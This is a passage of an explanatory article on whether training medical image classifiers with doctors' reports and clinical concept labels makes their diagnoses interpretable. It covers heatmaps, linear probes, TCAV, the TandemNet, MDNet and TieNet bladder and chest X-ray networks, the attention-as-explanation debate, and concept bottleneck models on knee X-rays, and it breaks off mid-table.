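# Training medical image classifiers with text and clinical concepts: does it make their diagnoses explainable?

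## What would it mean for a diagnosis network to explain itself in clinical terms?

A diagnosis network is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a CT scan or a photograph of a mole, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Developers train it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit. The finished network can be very accurate, but an output such as "malignant, 94%" gives a doctor no reasons to check. Some developers therefore also train the network on the text of doctors' reports on the images, or on labels for single findings such as a bone spur, and they often call the result interpretable. "Interpretable" could mean several things, some of which are much easier to show than others.

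### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer stores an image as a grid of brightness values. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. It passes them through dozens of layers, each of which slides small filters over the grid it receives and passes on the responses. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers to combinations of them. According to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), the grid goes from 28 by 28 positions with 256 values each at an early stage to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 values each at the end. Averaging over those 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image, called its features. For each diagnosis, the last layer computes a weighted sum by multiplying every feature by a learned weight and adding up the products.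 It then turns these sums into probabilities.

The layers rearrange the information in an image until a weighted sum can use it, but they don't add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a dump of raw computer code for the same scene. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. They also found that on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a weighted sum of ResNet-50's raw input pixels got 99% of the answers wrong, compared with 31% for a weighted sum of its deepest features.

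Training measures only the error in the diagnosis, so it doesn't label the network's features. Suppose one feature responds to a mixture of tumour spikes and rib shadow, and another responds to rib shadow alone. The last layer can subtract the second from the first to get a clean signal for spikes, so training doesn't push the network to separate the mixture. A doctor who inspected the features would see a column of numbers, none of which need correspond to anything in a textbook.

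Researchers can name a network's internal features after training it. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, took two large image models, one that encodes each picture as 1,536 numbers and one that uses 1,024, and trained a second network to convert those numbers into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. A vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) then described what the images behind each entry had in common. For the 100 entries per model that looked most coherent, a separate run of the same vision-language model picked the right description out of five in 70 cases for one image model and 83 for the other, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But the names concern anatomy, scan type, imaging plane and patient demographics, the scans exclude disease, and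 no clinician checked the descriptions.

### What a heatmap leaves open

The usual explanation in radiology is a heatmap (or saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the prediction. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, computes how strongly the score for a diagnosis would change with the values at each position of the network's last grid, and colours the image accordingly.

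Radiologists describe a lung nodule, a small round spot that may or may not be cancer, in words with fairly definite meanings. Spiculation is how much spikes stick out from its border, lobulation is how much the border bulges in rounded lobes, and texture is how solid the inside looks on the scan. *CIRDataset* (2022), which introduces a set of 956 spiculation and lobulation annotations, notes that the edge of a nodule, and spiculation above all, affects how likely the nodule is to be malignant.

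A heatmap that highlights a nodule's edge doesn't show which feature of the edge the network responded to. Spikes, lobes and a hazy boundary with the surrounding lung can all appear there, and a network that responded to any one of them would produce much the same heatmap. A 7 by 7 heatmap is also too coarse to trace a spike, since each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the input.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses as evidence, but not how it uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog picture for which the heatmaps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

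People can do badly when they try to fill that gap. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether they relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and judged which of the two mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

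Heatmaps do not even locate abnormalities reliably. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays and found that they failed several key criteria. One test was whether the map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The paper recommends training a network specifically to find abnormalities when their location is needed.

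### Two sources of names

If the features have no names, developers can supply names from two outside sources. One source is the written reports that hospitals already hold in large numbers. A pathologist who examines a prostate biopsy may write that the glands are fused or poorly formed, and training an image network with such text is called report supervision. The other source is concept labels, in which an expert or software records whether one named finding (a concept) is present in an image. On a knee X-ray, the labels might cover joint space narrowing and bone spurs, both signs of osteoarthritis. For a skin lesion, a dermatologist might record an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines. A network trained on such labels can output a concept score for each finding, a number indicating how strongly the finding is present.

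The clinical findings a network names are only as reliable as the labels it was trained on. In *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2018) built an early network of this kind for lung nodules. They used a public collection of CT scans in which up to four radiologists had rated each nodule on numbered scales. The network outputs a malignancy score and five findings: margin, texture, sphericity, subtlety (how hard the nodule is to see) and calcification. They left out spiculation and lobulation because the archive that hosts the scans had reported inconsistent ratings for those two. The label "malignant" was an average of the radiologists' suspicions, because the collection did not record the actual diagnoses.

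Datasets can record even the same clinical term differently. In the scans that Shen and colleagues used, spiculation is rated on its own scale from "marked" to "none". *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* (2025) uses annotations that list "spiculated/serrated" as one type of margin, alongside smooth, lobulated, ill-defined and notched.

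### Plausible and faithful

A post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap, is produced for a prediction that the network made without using it. A built-in explanation is part of the network's computation, as when a network first scores a set of findings and then uses the scores to reach the diagnosis. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 200 papers on built-in methods and gives the standard reason for preferring them, which is that an explanation generated separately from the network may not match how the network reached its prediction.

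In Rudin's criminal justice example of such a mismatch, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but never receives a person's race. Because race correlates with both inputs in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would still be a false explanation of the first model, because it relies on a factor that the first model does not use.

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a clinician would expect, and faithful if it correctly reports what the prediction depended on. It can be one without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the image background. A heatmap that highlights the printing is faithful but implausible, and it is very useful because it exposes the flaw. A heatmap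 that highlights the tumour while the network relies on something else is worse, because it looks just like a correct one (*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 radiology review).

A clinician can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but testing its faithfulness takes an experiment. Researchers can delete whatever the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes, or scramble the network's weights and check whether the explanation changes. Few have run such tests. The same review cites a count of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, of which 179 offered some form of explanation and one formally measured its quality.

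Measurements of plausibility need care too. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (Pınar, Yağın and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps for skin lesions with the lesions' outlines. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, three heatmap methods scored between 0.25 and 0.35. A fixed disc in the middle of the picture scored 0.47, because lesions are usually centred. This doesn't prove the heatmaps unfaithful, since a network might really use the surrounding skin. But a moderate overlap score isn't evidence that a heatmap is faithful, or even that it has located the lesion.

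### Looking for concepts in a finished network

Researchers can also look for a clinical finding, such as spiculation, in a network that was trained without labels for it. The simplest tool is the linear probe of Alain and Bengio. A researcher freezes the network, runs a few hundred radiologist-rated nodules through it, and collects the features. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of those features alone to predict which nodules are spiculated. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they take a measurement without changing the network. Researchers usually score a probe on new images with the AUROC, which measures how well its predictions separate spiculated nodules from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

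A high score shows that the features contain information about spiculation, or about something that goes along with it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the network uses this information in its diagnosis. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with synthetic tasks that probes could recover a property from language models with high accuracy even when the task did not need it. In medical imaging, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that the features of frozen networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin photographs also predicted patients' age, sex and race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, say it is unclear how to establish whether a network uses such characteristics in its diagnosis.

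Even layers with random weights transform images in useful ways. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for classifying handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. A probe's score therefore means little without a comparison to the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Kim and colleagues tried to get from presence to use with a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It begins like a probe. The researcher gathers images that show the concept and a random set for contrast, records the values that both sets produce at some layer, and fits a linear classifier between them. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector, v. For any image x, with layer values f(x) and with h as the function that turns those values into the score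 for a diagnosis, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV tests whether moving the layer's values a tiny step in the direction of the concept raises or lowers the score for the diagnosis. The TCAV score is the fraction of images with that diagnosis whose diagnosis score rises. Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the vector is meaningless, so the researchers repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose TCAV scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

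They applied this to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of more advanced disease also scored high. This was consistent with a known fault of the network, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The scores showed the problem in clinical terms, which a heatmap would not have done, and the doctor they consulted wanted to make the model give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

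TCAV has its own limitations. It counts only whether the score rises, not by how much, so a concept that raises the score very slightly for every image gets a perfect 1. The concept vector also captures whatever else the example images share. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEO pictures showed suits and ties. If the spiculated nodules in a researcher's example set are also the large ones, the "spiculation" vector may partly represent size.

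### Four claims in one word

When developers call a network interpretable because it works with clinical concepts, they may be making any of four claims:

1. The concept score tracks the finding it is named after.
2. The diagnosis depends on the concept score.
3. Nothing else decides the diagnosis.
4. Clinicians make better use of the output than they would without the concepts.

We need separate tests for whether a score measures the concept it is named after and whether the diagnosis depends on that score. A network could score spiculation perfectly on a side branch that the diagnosis doesn't use. The scores would closely match radiologists' ratings, but deleting the branch would change no diagnosis. Conversely, a score labelled "spiculation" might really measure size. Changing that score by hand would change the diagnosis, which would show that the network uses the score but not that the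 label is correct.

Published tests tend to check one claim at a time. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks the parts of an image that belong to a concept and checks whether the model's response for that concept changes. The results varied by concept, and the correlation was not statistically significant on two sets of retinal photographs. This tests whether a concept's score follows the finding it names, but not whether the diagnosis depends on that score. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether predictions depend on concepts, though outside medicine. Keeping only the five concepts that contributed most to each prediction preserved the model's full accuracy of 76.46%. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on those concepts, but the result would be the same if some of the concepts were misnamed.

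The claim that only the listed findings decide the diagnosis is the easiest to overlook. The lung nodule network of Shen and colleagues computes its malignancy score from the five findings and also directly from the image features used to predict them. Spiculation (spikes at the nodule's edge) is not one of the five, but it can still raise the score through those features, and a radiologist reading the list of findings could not tell. A concept bottleneck model removes the direct path from image features to diagnosis by computing the diagnosis from the concept scores alone.

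None of this shows that clinicians benefit. The dermatologists who advised on *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* objected to heatmaps because the colours covered the lesion, and they wanted to see for themselves whether the predicted features were there. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would have had this problem. Only studies with clinicians can settle whether named findings work better, and many of these studies are still tiny. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the encouraging result for concept explanations in prostate MRI comes from seven radiologists.

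## How do written reports train an image classifier, and what did the first such networks show?

In 2017 Zizhao Zhang and colleagues at the University of Florida published two networks that learned to diagnose bladder cancer from microscope images and doctors' reports on them. *TandemNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the reports as a second input that the network could do without after training. *MDNet* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to write the reports itself. Both papers present their network's diagnoses as interpretable.

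### The bladder reports

Both teams used the same dataset, built with the help of one pathologist. It consists of 1,000 images of 500 by 500 pixels, cut from stained tissue slides of 32 patients at risk of a papillary tumour, a growth of the bladder's lining. The pathologist wrote a paragraph on each image covering five features of the cells:

- nuclear pleomorphism, or how much the nuclei vary in size and shape
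- cell crowding
- cell polarity, or whether the cells line up in the usual direction
- mitosis, or whether cells are dividing
- how prominent the nucleoli are (small dense bodies inside the nuclei)

The pathologist then chose one of four conclusions: normal, low-grade, high-grade or insufficient information. Four other doctors, none of them bladder specialists, each wrote another description, giving every image five reports of 30 to 59 words. The four doctors consulted the pathologist's version as they wrote, so the five reports aren't independent readings.

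The researchers held out 200 images from six patients for testing. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore two images, and images from the same patient tend to look alike, so a gap of a few points could depend on which six patients were held out. A "correct" answer means only that the network agreed with one pathologist's conclusion about a small patch of tissue.

### TandemNet: a report the network can do without

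TandemNet's image network turns each picture into a 14-by-14 grid with 256 values at each position, which gives 196 image vectors, V₁ to V₁₉₆. A language network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) processes the report one word at a time, updating a running memory. Zhang and colleagues recorded the LSTM's state at the end of each sentence, which gave five text vectors, S₁ to S₅, one per described cell feature. They excluded the conclusion because the network has to predict it.

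The next step is attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes afresh for every case. With V̄ for the average of the image vectors and S̄ for the average of the text vectors, each image position i and each sentence j gets a score:

eᵢ = w · tanh(W₁Vᵢ + W₂S̄) + b

eⱼ = w · tanh(W₃Sⱼ + W₄V̄) + b

Training sets w, b and the four matrices W, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The score of an image position thus depends on the report as a whole, and the score of a sentence depends on the image as a whole. The network converts all 201 scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to form one combined vector c:

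αₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σₘ exp(eₘ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ αⱼSⱼ

Plotted over the picture, the 196 image weights form an attention map. The five text weights show which sentences counted most in the average.

The diagnosis does not come from c alone. A small classifier computes the probabilities p from c plus the plain average of the image vectors:

p = classifier(c + V̄)

Zhang and colleagues added V̄, which bypasses attention, so that corrections from the diagnosis error would reach the image network directly during training.

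They also wanted the network to work before a report had been written, so they randomly deleted the text in half of the training cases. At lower deletion rates, the network relied on the text and did badly without it, and at higher rates, accuracy fell both with and without text. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs. ResNet-18 is a larger image network already trained on everyday photographs.

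| Network | Image only | Image and report |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, no reports | 75.4% | – |
| TandemNet without the bypass | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| TandemNet | 82.4% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-18, no reports | 79.4% | – |
| TandemNet built on ResNet-18 | 84.9% | 88.6% |

The fair comparison is between 75.4% and 82.4%, because both networks take only the image as input. The seven-point gain amounts to 14 of the 200 test images. With ResNet-18, the gain was 5.5 points.

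The 89.9% is a different kind of result because a doctor must first examine the cells and describe them. Zhang and colleagues note that the text is easier to classify than the images. In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a classifier that received only the findings and impression sections of chest X-ray reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. Masking a dictionary of terms in the reports lowered the AUROC by less than 0.006, and adding the images to the full report lowered it by 0.026. Accuracy reported "with text" may therefore be a poor measure of how well the network classifies images.

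### MDNet: a network that writes the report

MDNet takes only the image as input. Its image network feeds both a classifier for the four conclusions and an LSTM that generates sentences. Zhang and colleagues split the writing into six tasks, one for each of the five cell features and one for the conclusion. They copied the image's features six times and gave each copy a different start signal, which sets which sentence the shared LSTM generates.

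The LSTM picks one word at a time, using the previous word, its running memory h and a weighted average z of the image grid. The weights at word t are

aₜ = softmax(W₅ tanh(W₆hₜ₋₁ + m))

where softmax is the same conversion of scores into weights as in TandemNet. Every word therefore has its own attention map.

The term m is a 14 by 14 map from the diagnosis classifier that shows how strongly each position supports a given conclusion. Zhang and colleagues added it because ordinary attention tended to spread smoothly over most of the picture. It sharpened the attention maps, but it also means that the map for a word such as "crowding" draws partly on the evidence for the diagnosis, so a sharp highlight on the tumour is weak evidence that the network has located crowding.

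Both the classifier and the LSTM send corrections, called gradients, back to the image network. MDNet mixes them in a weighted sum:

θ ← θ − λ[(1 − β) ∂L_diagnosis/∂θ + βη ∂L_language/∂θ]

Here θ stands for the image network's adjustable numbers, λ for the step size, and the two L terms for the errors in diagnosis and in wording. During training β rises from 0 to 1, so the image network gradually shifts from learning from the diagnosis labels to learning from the sentences. The factor η is 5 because the language gradient is much smaller than the diagnosis gradient. One of the six sentences states the conclusion, so the language gradient contains information about both the diagnosis and the cell features.

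MDNet's written conclusions were correct 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best baseline, a standard image-captioning system with its image network trained before its LSTM. The spread across five training splits was 1.5 points for MDNet and 4.8 for that baseline. The systems scored almost the same on measures of word overlap. Any LSTM could learn the fixed style of these reports, so Zhang and colleagues scored the conclusions separately.

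MDNet's language model and attention were also trained in the baseline's two stages, without the mixed gradients. Those versions got 72.7% and 71.6% of conclusions right, slightly worse than the baseline with the same image network. So writing one sentence per finding, with an attention map for every word, did not improve the diagnosis by itself, and the gain appeared only with joint training.

A second experiment came closer to testing the findings. The researchers removed the words about the conclusion from a report and had the network retrieve the best-matching image. The retrieved image had the right conclusion 78.6% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the best baseline. This shows that the network can connect a description of cells to the right sort of tissue, but not that it can distinguish crowding from pleomorphism, because a network that gauged only the overall severity of each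 description could do equally well.

MDNet's design also limits what its sentences can explain. The network generates the conclusion as a separate task, using the image features and not the other five sentences, so changing "severe crowding" to "no crowding" in the output would not change the conclusion.

### Why did reports improve accuracy?

The reports may have helped MDNet by teaching its image network to look for the cell features that pathologists use, but Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can easily memorize 800 training images, and moderate noise in its corrections makes that harder, an effect known as regularization. They propose that the language gradient, meaning the corrections that come from the report text, may act as such noise. If this were the full explanation, text with no clinical content might have helped about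 as much.

Another possibility is that the reports may have helped by repeating the diagnosis in other words, without teaching the network to recognize any single feature. For example, a description of crowded cells with large, irregular nuclei is nearly equivalent to the label "high-grade".

Shuffling the reports could separate these explanations. A researcher would train the same network once with the correct reports, once with reports assigned at random across all images, and once with reports swapped only between images that share a conclusion. In MDNet, each conclusion sentence would have to stay with its own image, or the shuffling would also teach wrong diagnoses. If random reports gave the same gain as correct ones, the content of the text would not matter. If random reports gave no gain but same-conclusion reports gave all of it, the text would be working as a second diagnosis label.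 Only a further gain from the correct pairing would show that the network had learned something from the particular findings in each image. Researchers would still have to test individual features to establish which findings it had learned.

Neither paper reports a control of this kind, and it seems that nobody has since run one on the bladder reports. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) ran one outside medicine, on networks that learn from captions as well as images. When captions were shuffled between tasks, the network for bird photographs did no worse than a baseline trained without language, but performance suffered on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. Randomly reordering the words within each caption made a difference for the birds but hardly any for the shapes. The results depend so much on the dataset that there's no good way to guess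 what shuffling would do to the bladder networks.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Both papers base much of their claim to interpretability on attention maps. For TandemNet, a pathologist who had not seen the results highlighted the regions that seemed important in some test images, and Zhang and colleagues report "surprisingly high consistency" with the network's maps. The MDNet team had a pathologist draw regions in the same way and found a fairly strong correspondence with that network's maps. Both comparisons were made by eye, without an overlap score or a simple baseline map.

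The comparison between MDNet's maps and the pathologist's drawings needed a baseline. The maps are brightest on the urothelium, the lining tissue in which these tumours grow, and mostly leave the surrounding tissue unmarked. A map that marked all the urothelium in every picture would also resemble the drawings, without picking out any of the five cell features. Agreement with a pathologist also shows at most that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to how the network made its diagnosis.

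Two years later, language researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on bidirectional LSTMs, using texts that ranged from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries.

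Attention agreed only weakly with the comparison measures. One of these ranked words by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence between two rankings and 1 means perfect agreement, its average match with attention was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In much simpler networks that process each word separately, the average was between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weak agreement, since its state at any one word may contain information from all the others.

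They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative film review, the original weights strongly emphasized the word "waste". They constructed another set that emphasized "was", and the prediction stayed essentially the same. Randomly scrambling the weights for that review typically changed the output by only 0.006. But when a network had recognized diabetes in a discharge summary, changing its attention usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such summaries reveal the diagnosis.

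In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the finding about weak agreement but objected to the swapped weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest of it, so weights set by hand for each text don't come from any real network. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another doesn't make the original false.

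In their own experiments, they first tested whether attention was needed at all, by fixing all the weights to be equal and retraining. On a task that sorted news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that it makes no sense to treat attention as an explanation there. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped somewhat.

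Next they trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This succeeded, though the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. Finally they handed the various weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with those of the rival network and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words are informative. (On a task about types of anaemia, the rival weights did just as well.)

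The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a plausible account of a prediction and a partial view into a network, but they warn against treating it as the only faithful account. People still cite the exchange in support of both sides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which is about finding the laws that apply to a legal case, reviews both positions and sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter.

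These experiments used text, so their numbers don't carry over to bladder images, but several of the problems do. The clearest example is TandemNet's bypass. An image position with an attention weight of zero still contributes to the diagnosis because it is part of the average V̄, so the attention map leaves out part of what the diagnosis depends on. The bypass seems to matter, since the version of TandemNet without it was 3 points less accurate on images alone and 4.3 points less accurate with reports.

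Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixed information also applies here. Each image position combines values from a wider area of the picture. TandemNet's LSTM carries its memory from one sentence to the next, so the vector for cell crowding, the second feature, can also contain information about nuclear pleomorphism, the first. Zhang and colleagues averaged the text weights over the dataset and found that pleomorphism had little effect on the low-grade label, while crowding had a large effect on the high-grade label. They offer this as an insight into how pathologists reach a diagnosis, but it could equally reflect where the LSTM stored the information.

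Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test would be easy to apply to TandemNet by training it with reports as before but keeping all the attention weights equal. If the network still reached about 82% accuracy on images alone, the attention maps would be a poor explanation of that accuracy. The Florida papers do not include this comparison.

### From bladder slides to chest X-rays

*TieNet* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2018) used a much larger collection, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. It combines an image network, an LSTM and attention over both words and image regions, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the diagnosis and report-writing errors. When a new X-ray has no report, TieNet generates one, then classifies the image using both the image features and the LSTM's internal states from writing the report. The text side therefore contributes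 to the diagnosis, unlike in MDNet.

The table gives average AUROCs, weighted by how common each disease is. The image-only column shows results from an earlier network, presented in the same work that introduced the dataset.

| Test set | Real report only | Image and real report | Image only | Image and generated report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| 900 hand-labelled reports | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.687 | 0.719 |
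| OpenI, a separate public collection | 0.957 | 0.966 | 0.741 | 0.798 |

The high scores with real reports are partly circular. Software had extracted the main dataset's labels from those same reports, so a network given the report could score well by reproducing the software's output. On the 900 cases that two radiologists labelled by hand, the report-only score dropped by 0.1, although the radiologists also worked from the reports. Adding a generated report to the image raised the score by 0.026 to 0.057, which is a more meaningful result. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the text, since TieNet also adds an LSTM and a new way of pooling image regions.

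As with heatmaps, a reader can't tell from TieNet's attention weights whether a highlighted word counted for or against a disease. In one sample output, the network put high weight on "effusion" (fluid around the lung), which appeared near "without" in the generated report, and correctly classified the X-ray as having no finding. Wang and colleagues also found that the generated reports read well even when they described diseases not in the image.

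Later designs mostly dropped the attention over report sentences and used the text to pre-train the image network. In *Contrastive Cross-Modal Pre-Training*, Liang, Greenwell and colleagues (2020) trained a network to match images with their reports, then reused its image features for diagnosis. This is a form of contrastive image-text training, which places an image close to its own text in a shared vector space and far from other texts. Other systems later generated written rationales for their diagnoses.

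In *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?*, Bergström, Yue and Johansson (2025) compared seven such pre-trained image networks on chest images. For five diagnoses that software had extracted from the reports, two networks trained to align images with text had their clearest advantage when labelled examples were scarce. Above about 1,000 examples, a network pre-trained on images alone overtook them. When the task was to predict the patient's age, which reports rarely discuss, the aligned networks fell behind the best of the others. Training with reports seems to make an image network focus on what doctors write down, which helps when the text contains the answer but can hurt on other tasks.

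Later work applied TandemNet's main idea, using reports in training and only images afterwards, through a method called distillation. Bergström and colleagues first trained a teacher network on images and reports together, then trained an image-only student to match both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. They also trained a student whose teacher had seen only images. The 2017 papers lacked this control, which helps separate the value of the reports from the value of having a teacher. Distilling from reports substantially improved results on some tasks, and in certain settings it mattered more than the choice of pre-training.

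## How does a concept bottleneck make a diagnosis depend on named findings?

MDNet writes a sentence about cell crowding and gives a diagnosis, but changing the sentence doesn't change the diagnosis. In a concept bottleneck model, the part that makes the diagnosis receives only scores for named findings, so the diagnosis depends on them. A doctor who disagrees with a score can replace it and see what the diagnosis becomes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee X-rays. Researchers had tried the idea around 2009 for recognizing faces and animals, but networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon became more accurate.

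### Two parts in a row

Let x be an image, c the list of concept labels that experts recorded for it, and y the true diagnosis or grade. A hat marks a network's estimate. The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, is an ordinary image network with one output per concept. The second part, f, is a much smaller network, or just a weighted sum, that takes only those few numbers as input. Koh and colleagues build such a model by taking a standard diagnosis network, resizing one of its layers to have one number per concept, and adding a training penalty that pulls each number towards its concept label. Experts have to label the concepts in the training images, but the trained model takes only an image as input.

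As an invented example, suppose f grades arthritis of the knee from two scores, one for narrowing of the joint space and one for bone spurs:

ŷ = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

For one X-ray, g scores narrowing as 2 and spurs as 1, so the grade is 1.6. A radiologist finds the joint space normal and changes the narrowing score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.4. Replacing a score by hand and recomputing the result is called an intervention.

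The same labels could also train a multi-task network, which computes the findings and the grade as separate outputs from shared image features. It might show the radiologist the same three numbers, but the same edit would not change the grade. A third design computes the grade from both the concept scores and a direct contribution from the image, called a side channel.

| Design | How it computes the grade | Grade before the edit | Grade after the edit |
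|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Multi-task network | Directly from image features | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | 0.3 × narrowing + 0.2 × spurs + 0.8 from the image | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A list of concepts may omit something that matters for the diagnosis, so some developers add a side channel that carries image information to the diagnosis without passing through the named concepts. The lung nodule network of Shen and colleagues has one. A side channel's output comes from the same pixels as the concept scores, so it may already reflect a finding such as narrowing. Editing the narrowing score then removes only part of that finding's influence on the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly change a single concept in such a network.

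An intervention shows how the model's grade depends on a concept score, but not how changing the finding itself would affect the patient. Setting narrowing to 0 does not show what would happen if a surgeon widened the joint. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck could still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score could improve the prediction, even though making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis.

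### Three ways to train the parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. Independent training fits f to the experts' concept labels and g to the images, without any contact between the two:

f = argmin Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

g = argmin Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the training images and j indexes the concepts. L_Y is the error in the diagnosis, and L_C is the error in one concept, for example the squared difference between estimate and label. "Argmin" means choosing the version of f or g with the smallest total error.

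Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to the scores that g actually produces:

f = argmin Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f, g = argmin Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes errors in the concepts relative to errors in the diagnosis. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. As it shrinks to 0, the model becomes a standard network whose intermediate values need not match any concept. In between, training can move a concept score away from its label when this improves the diagnosis enough to outweigh the added concept error. This is one way a score can carry information beyond its own concept, which is called leakage.

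The choice of training scheme matters when someone corrects a score. Suppose g reports bone spurs at half their true severity. Sequential training can compensate by doubling the weight on spurs from 0.4 to 0.8. A knee with spurs of severity 2 then gets a score of 1, which contributes the correct 0.8 to the grade. But when a radiologist corrects the score to 2, the contribution rises to 1.6, twice what it should be. With independent training the weight stays at 0.4, so the grade is too low before the correction but accurate afterward.

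### The knee experiment

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. They kept each patient's images together when dividing the data into training and test sets. They trained models to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the usual measure of osteoarthritis severity on X-rays. The grade normally runs from 0 to 4, but they merged the two lowest grades, leaving a scale of 0 to 3.

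The model used ten concepts. Eight were for bone spurs and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone next to the joint), each labeled on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone. The other two were for narrowing in the inner and outer halves of the joint. The model left out eight more findings that the study had recorded, including cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images and including them made the grades less accurate.

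The table gives root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a miss and count large misses more heavily. The grade error is in grades, and the concept error is in standard deviations because the researchers put all ten concepts on a common scale.

| Network | Grade error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680, using linear probes |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | – |
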